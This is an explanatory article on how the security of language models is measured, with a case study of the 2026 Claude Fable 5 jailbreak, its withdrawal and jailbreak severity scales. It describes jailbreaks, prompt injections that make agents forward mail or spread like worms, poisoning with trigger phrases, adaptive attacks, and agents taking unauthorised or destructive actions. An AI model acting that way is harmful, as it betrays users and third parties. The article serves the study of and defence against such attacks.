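# Whether current AI systems are secure, and how the security of deployed language models is assessed

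## What it means to call a language model secure

The security of a language model is how well the system keeps to its intended limits when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. A large language model is a neural network, trained on a very large amount of human writing, that generates text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer these models through chat windows and programming interfaces. They also build them into agents, which are programs in which a model reads email, browses the web or runs code on somebody's behalf. Developers set limits on what these systems should do. For example, a chatbot should not help anyone make a nerve agent, and an email assistant should not forward its owner's emails to a stranger.

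Developers, governments and independent testers disagree about whether today's models are secure. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because people use "secure" to mean different properties and then measure different ones.

### Security and reliability

Security is most easily confused with reliability, which is how often a system does what it should in ordinary use, when nobody is trying to make it fail. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising, defines a reliable system as one that performs as required, without failure, for a given time under the conditions of expected use. In the same framework, a secure system maintains its confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use. Roughly, this means outsiders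 cannot read what they should not, tamper with what the system does, or knock it out of service.

Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, makes a similar distinction under different names. He treats misbehaviour as a security problem if the input is malicious and as a safety problem otherwise. He concedes that the distinction can blur. Chatbots sometimes refuse innocent requests, so ordinary people learn to push, for instance by claiming they will lose their jobs if they get no help, and the same words from someone malicious would count as an attack.

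An example shows how much the two properties can differ. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to only one input in a million, but does so every time it receives that input. In ordinary use, this is a very low failure rate. Rescorla cites a report that OpenAI was serving more than two billion queries a day in 2025; at that volume, the flaw would produce about 2,000 harmful answers a day, scattered among people who weren't looking for them. But an attacker who finds the input can get the harmful answer every time, and so can anyone who reads it if the attacker posts it on a forum. The one-in-a-million rate depends on how ordinary people choose their inputs, so it doesn't apply to an attacker, who chooses them differently.

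Let f(x) be the probability that the model fails on input x. Unreliability is the average of f(x) over the inputs that ordinary users send. Insecurity is closer to the maximum of f(x) over all the inputs that an attacker can find and deliver. In the example, the average is 0.000001 and the maximum is 1. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, reports that average-case and worst-case performance can conflict, since systems that developers optimise for accuracy alone tend to perform worse under attack, and hardening a system can reduce its accuracy.

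A secure system can also be unreliable. A chatbot that refuses every request gives no forbidden help but is useless, and NIST lists "inaccurate but secure" systems among the undesirable ones. Rescorla mentions an agent that began deleting all the messages of a Meta employee who works on AI safety, although nobody had attacked it. He also describes a malicious email that, when an agent summarises it, causes the agent to send its owner's mail to an outsider. In both cases, the harm occurs when a program carries out the model's output as a command. But a tester can estimate the risk of spontaneous deletion by running the agent on thousands of ordinary tasks and counting the failures, whereas estimating the risk from the email requires someone to write malicious emails skilfully.

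### Secure against whom

Testing a claim of security requires a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, what they can access and what resources they have. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. The attacker may want to disrupt the service, make it work against its intended purpose, extract private information, or get around restrictions on its use, which Vassilev and colleagues call misuse enablement. They may be able to send prompts, alter documents that the model will later read, change the model's parameters, or tamper with its training data. A white-box attacker knows the system completely, a black-box attacker has little beyond the public interface, and many real attackers fall in between.

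A user who wants forbidden help from a model, and can only send it prompts, may try a jailbreak. This is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards (any measures meant to stop misuse). Vassilev and colleagues describe two mechanisms behind many hand-made jailbreaks. Some make the model's training to follow instructions outweigh its training to refuse. Others put the request in a form that the model can interpret but that its safety training never covered. A jailbreak may work for a single request or may be universal, working across many separate requests, and some transfer to models other than the one on which the attacker developed them. The user gets the help they asked for, and the harm falls on third parties.

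An outsider who plants text never talks to the model. They write a web page, an email or a file in a code repository that contains hidden instructions, and wait for somebody's agent to read it. The hidden instructions are called a prompt injection. (Vassilev and colleagues use that term more broadly and call the planted kind "indirect"; below, it means only the planted kind.) The attack works because current models take in instructions and data through the same channel, a flaw that a later section discusses. The user is honest in this case and is usually the victim. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of an email that instructs an assistant to forward private messages to the attacker, and of another that makes the assistant send copies of the attack to everyone in the contact list, so that it spreads like a worm.

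Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does little against this attack, because forwarding an email is a routine task for an assistant. It is wrong here only because the request came from an attacker instead of the user. A model could resist every attempt to extract a recipe for a weapon and still hand over its user's inbox, or it could protect the inbox and give out the recipe.

Other attackers want to steal or sabotage the model itself or the data around it. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and RAND, an American research organisation, describes them as the core of a model's intelligence and capabilities. A thief who breaks into a server and copies the weights can run the model without the developer's knowledge. A rival can also copy a model through distillation, which means sending it huge numbers of queries and training another model on the answers. Rescorla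 puts one such campaign, which Anthropic attributes to the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at over three million exchanges. That is hard to spot because it is very little compared with a large provider's daily traffic.

The same attacker may instead want private data. Language models memorise some of their training data, and researchers have extracted email addresses and phone numbers by giving models the text that came just before them. A saboteur may use data poisoning, which means planting material in the training set so that the finished model misbehaves. Vassilev and colleagues describe a version in which the poisoned data teaches the model a hidden trigger phrase that acts as a universal jailbreak. They add that the poisoned data may need to be only a small part of the training set.

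The list could also include the model's provider, which Rescorla counts as a possible attacker because customers give it medical and financial details and have no real means of checking what it does with them. But the cases from 2025 and 2026 in the sections below mainly concern users who jailbreak a model and outsiders who plant text for it to read, so their results are not evidence about theft or poisoning. For example, a developer could stop every jailbreak and still leave the model's weights exposed to theft on a badly defended server.

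### What a deployed system consists of

A commercial chatbot consists of much more than a model. Providers differ, but a message typically goes through something like the following.

The provider first decides who may send messages, through account checks that can range from an email address to proof of identity, and it can cap the number of queries. A classifier, which is a separate AI system, may then screen each message and block input it classifies as dangerous. A similar classifier may screen the model's reply before the user sees it. The operator places a system prompt before the user's message, with standing instructions about the model's role and what it should avoid. The trained model then processes the text. Its own safeguard is refusal training, which is additional training on examples that makes it decline certain requests. The effects of this training are stored in the model's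 weights, along with everything else it has learnt.

If the system is an agent, it also has tools, such as one for sending email. The model only writes structured text that names a tool. A surrounding program, which Rescorla calls the agent wrapper, detects that text, runs the tool and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the model writes an ordinary reply, and the wrapper may run many tools before then without notifying the user.

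The provider also logs activity, looks for people who keep probing the model, closes accounts and fixes weaknesses as they are discovered.

Every layer can fail. System prompts leak so often that the OWASP project on generative AI security, quoted by Rescorla, tells developers not to treat them as secret or rely on them as a security control. Classifiers are AI systems too, and attackers can fool them. The usual argument for combining layers is that an attack must get past all of them, but how much this helps depends on whether the layers fail against the same attacks. Suppose 20 per cent of a set of attacks gets past the model's refusal training and 5 per cent gets past the classifier. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, 1 per cent gets past both, but if every attack that fools the classifier also fools the model, 5 per cent does. Vassilev and colleagues warn that such detection systems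 may fail in ways that correlate with the failures of the models they monitor. Testers therefore have to attack the whole product to assess its security, rather than multiply the scores of its parts.

A test of the bare model and a test of the product can therefore give different results even when both tests are sound. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, found that agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs of a hacking evaluation. According to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, the agents had unrestricted internet access and the tests ran without cyber safeguards, so as to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Because the public does not get the models in that state, the result is poor evidence of what a customer could make the product do, though it is good evidence of what the models can do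 without the outer layers.

A language model with tools can be more dangerous than the bare model because it can take actions as well as write text. A chat model that follows a planted instruction writes a bad paragraph, whereas an agent built on the same model may download and run an untrusted program. Testing only the chat model would miss most of the risk.

A test of the product can also go out of date sooner than a test of the weights, because a provider can tighten a classifier overnight without changing the weights. With an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, the bare model may be the only thing worth testing, because the person running it can leave out the filters. Rescorla notes that undoing the refusal training also takes fairly little effort.

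### Attack success rates, and what repetition does to them

Testers commonly summarise a security test as an attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed. If 1,000 attempts produce 10 forbidden answers, the rate is 1 per cent. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats any such rate as an estimate of the probability of success under a threat model, which consists of a criterion for success, a distribution of harmful goals, and the conditions under which the attacker works. Changing any of these can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

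The criterion is less reliable than it looks because a judge decides whether each reply counts as a success. The judge may be a person, another language model or a script that searches for certain words. A script that counts every reply without an apology as a success will record a polite but meaningless reply as a breach. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that even a precise criterion can have nothing to do with safety, such as one that defines undesirable behaviour as any reply containing the word "hibiscus".

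Then there is the counting rule. Some studies allow one attempt per harmful request; others allow many and count a success if any of them works. To compare rates across such studies, on Chouldechova and colleagues' analogy, is to set two-year survival on one drug against three-year survival on another. How badly it misleads follows from a short calculation. Let each attempt succeed with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 - p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 - p)^k, so the probability of at least one success is

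1 - (1 - p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success (p = 1 per cent), an attacker who makes 100 attempts (k = 100) has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The chance reaches 50 per cent at 69 attempts. On these assumptions, a defence that stops 99 per cent of attacks is more likely than not to fail against someone who spends an afternoon trying.

The assumptions are wrong, though, in both directions. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), provides a clear example. CAISI staff tested an agent running on a late-2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces from researchers at ETH Zurich. The planted instructions had five malicious goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to an untrusted recipient to stealing the user's largest files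 and holding them for ransom. The average success rate was 57 per cent with one attempt at each goal and 80 per cent after 25 attempts. With p = 57 per cent, the formula predicts that all 25 attempts would fail less than once in a billion times.

Repetition helped the attacker, then, but far less than independent draws at a common rate would have done. Success rates differed widely from one goal to another, and an attack that has almost no chance against a given goal will mostly fail again on the next try. (The average hides severity as well. CAISI found that running a malicious script was both among the likelier hijacks and among the most damaging, while mass theft of data seldom worked but would matter a great deal when it did.)

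Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) model this unevenness in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They give each harmful request its own success probability and assume that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. After a large number N of attempts on each request, the share of requests that have succeeded at least once is approximately 1 - C × N^(-α), where C is a constant. When α is small, many requests have almost no chance of success, so this share rises slowly as N grows.

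The table shows results from the exact form of their model alongside two extreme cases. All three imaginary systems would have the same 1 per cent success rate in a test that allowed only one attempt.

| Attempts per request | Every request succeeds 1% of the time | Chances vary (Beta, α = 0.1, β = 9.9) | One request in 100 always succeeds, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% | 1% |
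| 100 | 63% | 22% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 37% | 1% |

The same happens with real attacks. When Feng and colleagues tried two published attack methods on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, the one that did worse on a single attempt had overtaken the other by the fifteenth, so which attack was stronger depended on how many attempts the attacker got. The model they fitted also has some practical use. From 100 attempts per request, it predicted the attack success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of under 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simple baseline. The fit holds only for the particular attack, target, judge and set of requests that produced it.

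It also assumes that repeated tries at one request are independent of each other. Here the error is in the opposite direction, because an attacker can learn from each refusal and change the next attempt, so the fiftieth may be much better than the first. Researchers call this an adaptive attack, in contrast to a static attack, which is fixed in advance. When CAISI compared the two in the AgentDojo setting, the strongest existing attack hijacked the Claude agent 11 per cent of the time. Red-teamers (people who attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses) from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model, using one portion of the user tasks and testing on tasks they had held back. The best of these succeeded 81 per cent of the time, and the new attacks also worked in three other simulated environments they weren't designed for.

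The provider of a deployed model may ban an attacker's account after the tenth suspicious prompt, or fix the weakness before the attacker returns. A laboratory test that permits a thousand uninterrupted attempts omits these responses, but limiting the test to one attempt would exclude nearly everything an attacker does. An attack success rate means very little without the number of attempts, the rule for counting successes, and some account of whether the attacker could adapt.

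### Three standards for the word

Even with the threat model settled and the measurement done properly, people apply the word "secure" by at least three different standards.

The weakest standard is that nobody knows of an attack that works. Whether a system meets it depends partly on how hard people have looked. The Claude agent came reasonably close when attacks succeeded 11 per cent of the time, but was far from meeting it after a skilled team had worked on attacking it. Vassilev and colleagues observe that new defences often appear very powerful and are then quickly broken by kinds of attack their designers did not foresee, and they want anyone who proposes a defence to try to break it as well. Even this standard is hard for agents to meet. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which people attacked 13 advanced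 models and found at least one working hijack for each.

The strictest standard is that no attack is possible within the threat model. Parts of cryptography meet it, with proofs that hold under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues report that no comparable proofs exist for the learning algorithms behind current AI systems, and that some theoretical results already limit how well popular defences can ever work. Formal verification, which engineers use to prove properties of avionics software, is still too expensive for models of today's size. Nobody can currently justify the claim that a language model as a whole meets this standard, but narrow properties of the system around the model can meet it. For example, an agent that has no tool for sending data out of a closed environment cannot send any out by tool call, whatever text it reads. Rescorla describes current best practice as assuming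 that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do.

The third standard falls between these two and is the one most locks and safes have to meet. It requires that an attack take more resources than the expected attacker will commit, including money, time, skill, computing power and the accounts lost along the way. This standard seems the most useful of the three for hosted models, and FAR.AI, a research organisation whose results appear below, has tried to measure it directly. But it depends on a guess about who will attack. Vassilev and colleagues caution that current evaluations may miss weaknesses that people with more time, resources or luck than the testers could find.

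Security also depends on the expected attacker's alternatives. If a freely downloadable model gives nearly the same help, an attacker has little reason to spend weeks breaking the guarded one, and breaking it would do little extra harm. The relevant measure is the capability gain, meaning what a successful jailbreak gives an attacker beyond the tools and models already within reach. Rescorla thinks that well-funded attackers will always be able to use open models, and that the most a provider can do is force them to supply their own computers and accept results slightly behind the best. The effort an attack requires can also drop sharply. An expert may need weeks to find a jailbreak, but once it is public, others only have to copy it until the provider fixes the vulnerability.

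## Claude Fable 5: a security claim, a jailbreak and a withdrawal

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, it claimed fairly little about the model's resistance to attack. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology as "strong" and gives them as the reason the company can offer the model to all users. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the company considers them as robust as the safeguards on the previous version, Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the developer's report on the model's tests and safeguards at release, states in its summary that the company had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1."

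That statement covers only what a search found. Undiscovered jailbreaks could still exist, as could known ones rated below critical, presumably on the severity scale that Anthropic drafted in the summer. The statement therefore applies the weakest standard of security, that nobody knows of a working attack, and only to the worst attacks. It also gives no assurance about prompt injection, because it concerns only jailbreaks. In the same summary, Anthropic writes that it is still working on its classifiers' robustness and has meanwhile set them to block some harmless requests.

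Anthropic made a bolder security claim in June 2026, when it launched Fable 5, the first model in the series. Three days later, after researchers at Amazon had found a way past the model's safeguards, a US government order led the company to withdraw it. Much of the vocabulary in these newer claims comes from the argument over whether that jailbreak mattered.

### The launch and the tests behind it

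Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5. The two are the same trained model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5 to a small number of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing, which it runs in collaboration with the US government. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a model "made safe for general use". Anthropic also rated the underlying model above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the safety claim depended almost wholly on the safeguards.

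The most important of these were classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by distillation. When a classifier fires, the user gets an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and a notice of the switch. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. The Fable 5 system card reports that, with this switch in place, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. A jailbreak would therefore give an attacker roughly the difference in capability between Opus 4.8 and an unguarded Mythos 5.

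SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that the safeguards blocked every offensive cyber task when nobody was trying to evade them. That is a useful minimum but little evidence of security, because the test had no attacker. The article also reports that Anthropic then ran an automated attacker that had 400 turns to complete an offensive task. Whenever a classifier stopped it, the attacker could "rewind" to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. It succeeded 5.4 per cent of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6 per cent against Opus 4.8.

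A tenfold improvement against such a persistent attacker is good evidence that the classifiers had some effect. The 5.4 per cent figure is harder to interpret. Anthropic cautioned that the tasks were mostly simple, some requiring only the encryption of files on a remote server, and that it had not yet seen a jailbreak succeed on more complex and realistic tasks in the production system. Administrators routinely encrypt files, so encryption may well be harder for a classifier to recognise as an attack than a long intrusion. If so, the figure overstates the danger from serious attacks, though it is still well above zero.

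Human testers were part of the evidence too. As Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports, more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, and Anthropic judged the safeguards "robust enough for a general release". (SC Media mentions a handful of successful jailbreaks of a lesser kind.) How much does a fruitless search of 1,000 hours prove? Suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks at random at a constant rate of r per hour. The probability of finding none in 1,000 hours is then

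e^(-1000r)

The probability of finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours stays above 5 per cent as long as the discovery rate, r, is below about 0.003 per hour, or one discovery every 333 hours. So the result is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a universal jailbreak that ten equally skilled people would find in about a week of full-time work. The true rate may be far lower, and *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) later reported a search that also found no universal jailbreak on Fable 5.

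Outsiders disagreed from the first week. Information Age's *Anthropic releases ‘Mythos-level’ chatbot to public* quotes Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the security company Ledger, who thought that safeguards of this type had repeatedly failed against even lazy adversaries. The article also reports that the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly gave Fable 5 real, authorised, multi-step exploitation work. Every turn went to Opus 4.8, as Anthropic had promised. Somebody else announced a jailbreak shortly after the launch, but SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic said it was not a real one.

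### The order of 12 June

On Friday 12 June, the US Department of Commerce put both models under export controls, which restrict who may receive or use a technology. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reports that the order took effect immediately and required Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own non-citizen staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Opus 4.8 and the company's other models stayed available.

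*Fable’s Return and Fallout* describes this as the first government intervention to lead to the suspension of general access to a model. Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. In February, the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it declined to supply a version of its model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, notes that Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

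Most of the public information about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic, which is not a neutral source. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities through prompting. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learnt of the researchers' report and issued the order. Anthropic then spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government, and trained a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in the report.

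On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, confirmed the change on X. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. That figure is for a static attack. An attacker who knows that the old technique has stopped working will change it, and in CAISI's hijacking tests new attacks did far better than existing ones. CAISI is part of the department that had issued the order. According to Anthropic, its researchers tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, which the Amazon researchers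 had got past, and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

### What the classifiers were supposed to block

Whether the researchers broke anything important depends on what Anthropic wanted the classifiers to stop. After the relaunch, Anthropic published a list that sorts cybersecurity work into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
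| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware, sabotage of power or water systems, smuggling out stolen data | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, escaping from a virtual machine, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block it until Anthropic has better ways to restrict access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
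| Benign use | Debugging, patching, log analysis, taking malware apart to study it | Allow it; a block is probably an error |

Prohibited uses are those that help attackers far more than defenders, although defenders regularly use some of the listed techniques, such as ways of evading detection software. The high-risk category is awkward because a penetration tester with a client's permission to break into its network can send the model the same request as a criminal without permission.

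Finding vulnerabilities appears in two rows of the table. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to help find flaws that other models could also find, because defenders need to fix them, but to withhold flaws that only a model of its class could find. Someone who pastes in a program and asks for its bugs sends the same request in either case, so a classifier that reads only the request can't distinguish the two cases. A classifier that reads the answer would have to judge how hard the bug was to find, which depends on what competitors' models can do at the time.

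Anthropic deals with such doubts by means of a safety margin: it sets the classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless. A simple model shows how this is supposed to work against jailbreaks. Let a classifier give each request a danger score and block every score above a threshold t. Suppose that all truly harmful requests score above some higher value h. The safety margin is

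m = h - t

A jailbreak that disguises requests so that each score drops by d lets through requests that used to score between t and t + d. If d is smaller than m, none of these are harmful, because even the mildest harmful request still scores above t. If d is larger than m, some harmful requests get through as well. For instance, with h = 80 and t = 50, a 20-point drop lets through only harmless requests, while a 40-point drop also lets through the harmful requests that used to score between 80 and 90.

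In real classifiers, the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap, and a disguise may work on one request and fail on the next. The simplified model still captures the distinctions in *Redeploying Fable 5*. *Redeploying Fable 5* calls a jailbreak minor if it unlocks only requests in the margin or, sometimes, ambiguous ones. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks some specific harmful behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic had made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model, and it classed every jailbreak reported by the end of June as minor.

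The safety margin mostly inconveniences honest users. Suppose that one session in 10,000 comes from an attacker. A classifier that flags 5 per cent of a million sessions flags 50,000, of which at most 100 can involve an attacker. Anthropic said that the new classifier in the June repair flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thought the original safeguards were worth the inconvenience. He argued that Anthropic was never going to offer everyone Mythos 5, so without the safeguards users would have had Opus 4.8 all of the time instead of 5 per cent of the time.

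Anthropic has since been narrowing the blocks. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes an update that made the biology classifier fire on many fewer harmless requests, and with Fable 5.2 the company recorded about 55 per cent fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 (60 per cent fewer in cybersecurity and 40 per cent fewer in biology). By the arithmetic above, nearly all the blocks fall on honest people, so security could be unchanged, but the drop isn't evidence that it is. If the 50,000 firings fell to 22,500, the total would be almost the same whether the classifier still caught all 100 attackers or missed half of them, so only a test that includes attackers can show whether security has changed.

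### Whether the bypass was a failure

Anthropic argued in June that the jailbreak had given nobody anything new. It reported testing less capable models on the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report and finding that many of them, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same ones. For the single piece of exploit code, it lists eight models that could produce the same demonstration, among them Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. If these results are right, an attacker could have obtained the same output without jailbreaking Fable 5.

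As an argument about harm, this seems sound to me only as far as the comparison was fair. The published account leaves that open because Anthropic does not state how many attempts or how much guidance each model had. A bug is much easier to find once someone knows which file to look in, so confirming a known flaw does not show that a model would have found it unaided.

A larger gap is that the comparison with weaker models covers only the outputs the Amazon researchers obtained, whereas an attacker would care about the most difficult output the same technique could obtain. If the technique also worked on flaws that only Mythos 5 could find, the equal performance of weaker models on easy flaws would not be reassuring. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but describes no trial of it on harder targets. Such a trial would do more to settle the dispute than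 having more weaker models reproduce the original output.

The opposite view, that a bypassed safeguard has failed whatever the model then outputs, is correct under the definition of security used here. Anthropic meant the classifiers to block these requests, the researchers got them through, and Anthropic considered the bypass serious enough to warrant a new classifier. The bypass is also evidence about future attacks. It shows that d is greater than zero in the model above, and an attacker who has moved the score by 20 points has reason to try to move it by 40.

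Taken strictly, however, this view has odd consequences. Opus 4.8 could produce the same output, and it stayed on sale throughout. A rule that counts bypasses and ignores outputs would favour the model with fewer safeguards, because it has fewer to bypass. It would also penalise a developer for leaving a wide safety margin, because a classifier that blocks a larger number of harmless requests creates more opportunities for harmless "jailbreaks". The developer could then fix any such failure by declaring the blocked behaviour allowed.

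In the September system card, Anthropic writes that Fable 5.1 will allow vulnerability discovery in source code at every level of access, including the public one. Writing exploits is still prohibited. But customers can apparently now ask directly for much of what the Amazon researchers needed a jailbreak to get in June, and the model's underlying cyber capabilities match or exceed those of Mythos 5. If the change was sensible, it is hard to see the June output as an emergency. The change also shows how much a model's "intended limits" depend on the developer's decisions.

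Anthropic probably had the better case about the damage this jailbreak could do, but a weaker one about what the jailbreak revealed. A government with a few days to decide would have found it easier to establish that someone had got past the classifiers than to measure how much they had gained, because that requires experiments on other models. There was also no agreed way to report that gain.

### Anthropic's severity scale

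Software security has for years used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw in a program a severity score that vendors and governments both understand. Anthropic proposed a counterpart for jailbreaks when Fable 5 returned, and soon afterwards published a draft called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). Its levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

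A finding's level depends on its scores on four axes. The most important is capability gain over the tools and models an attacker already has. The top score of 4 is for output that matches a domain expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. A technique that produces a hundred supposed flaws, of which three are real, scores lower because the attacker still needs the expertise to identify the real ones. If the gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0.

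Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack a technique works on; a technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero. Ease of weaponisation measures how little effort and skill someone who already has the technique needs to turn it into a working attack. The skill here is with language models, whereas capability gain concerns hacking skill, so a jailbreak can be very useful to expert hackers but too fiddly for most of them to operate. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the top score, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, scores zero.

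Anthropic adds the four scores to get a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. They may raise it if a single output is dangerous enough to require a response by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software. The sum alone would understate the severity of a narrow, unreliable jailbreak that produced one such output. Reviewers may also raise the level when no quick fix exists, or when the jailbreak is more dangerous in combination with other open findings.

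The draft illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a logging component widely used in Java software. The flaw came to light in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding it at different dates. In the versions set in December 2021, Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model can find the flaw, so the capability gain is high and the jailbreak is rated severe. In the present-day version, the model gives the same answer to the same request, but every scanner already detects Log4Shell. The capability gain is therefore zero, so the scoring stops there and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

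On Anthropic's own test results, the Amazon jailbreak would presumably be rated CJS-0, like Log4Shell today, because it provided no gain, however broad or easy the technique was. The scale thus builds the company's position in the June dispute into its rules. That doesn't make the scale wrong, since a severity score should reflect harm, and harm depends on the alternatives. But it makes the choice of baseline decisive, and the baseline has some awkward properties.

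A jailbreak's severity score depends partly on other developers' failures. If a rival sells a capable model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of everyone else's models become less severe, and each company can truthfully say that an attacker would have gone elsewhere. Openly available models raise the baseline permanently because nobody can recall them. The score can also rise without any change in the technique. A jailbreak that unlocked nothing special in one model may also work on a much more capable successor, so a finding rated CJS-0 needs to be scored again at each release.

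Recent figures give a rough idea of how large the gain might be. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own benchmark, against 81.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. The lead is fairly small, and some of it could be memory, since the vulnerabilities were already public. Anthropic also relays a report from an unnamed security firm that, of the confirmed bugs Mythos found, one in six was missed by every other frontier model the firm tested. If that holds up, a jailbreak of Fable 5.2, which shares Mythos's underlying model, would add little for about five-sixths of such bugs, because other models can already find them, and the safeguards would matter mainly for the remaining sixth.

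Not every scale works like this. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug-bounty programme for AI models, scores a jailbreak from 0 to 10 with the formula

10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

where BV is the share of vendors affected, BM the share of models, RT the share of subjects to which an attacker can adapt the technique, and FD the average fidelity of the output. In 0DIN's example, a technique that affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, carries over to 2 of 3 subjects and has 80 per cent fidelity scores 6.95. The formula has no term for what the attacker could have done anyway. A jailbreak that extracted the Log4Shell flaw would score the same in 2021 and today, provided it worked on the same share of models. This is closer to the view that a bypass is a failure whatever comes out, and it is probably the better measure for someone who wants to know how badly safeguards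 are holding up across the industry.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, published version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari, in *Explained*, says the framework aims to provide a common way to measure the severity of attempts to get past cybersecurity safeguards. Every member already had a policy that named advanced cyber threats as a key risk. But thresholds for such risks can be hard to set and evaluate, as the Forum had conceded in February in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), so it had reason to want a common measure.

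According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the framework gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3, two for severity and two for likelihood. The total determines a rating from low to critical. The axes closely resemble Anthropic's.

| | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: nothing beyond existing tools. 4: expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts | 0: nothing beyond existing models and tools. 3: about what the model could do without safeguards |
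| Breadth or scope | 0: works on a single vulnerability | 0: works for one action or target. 3: works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign |
| Ease of use | Higher when the user needs less skill with language models | 0: a knowledgeable person must steer it. 3: a novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | 0: months of specialist work, or a confidential report. Top score: already public | 0: needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure. 3: anyone can look it up |
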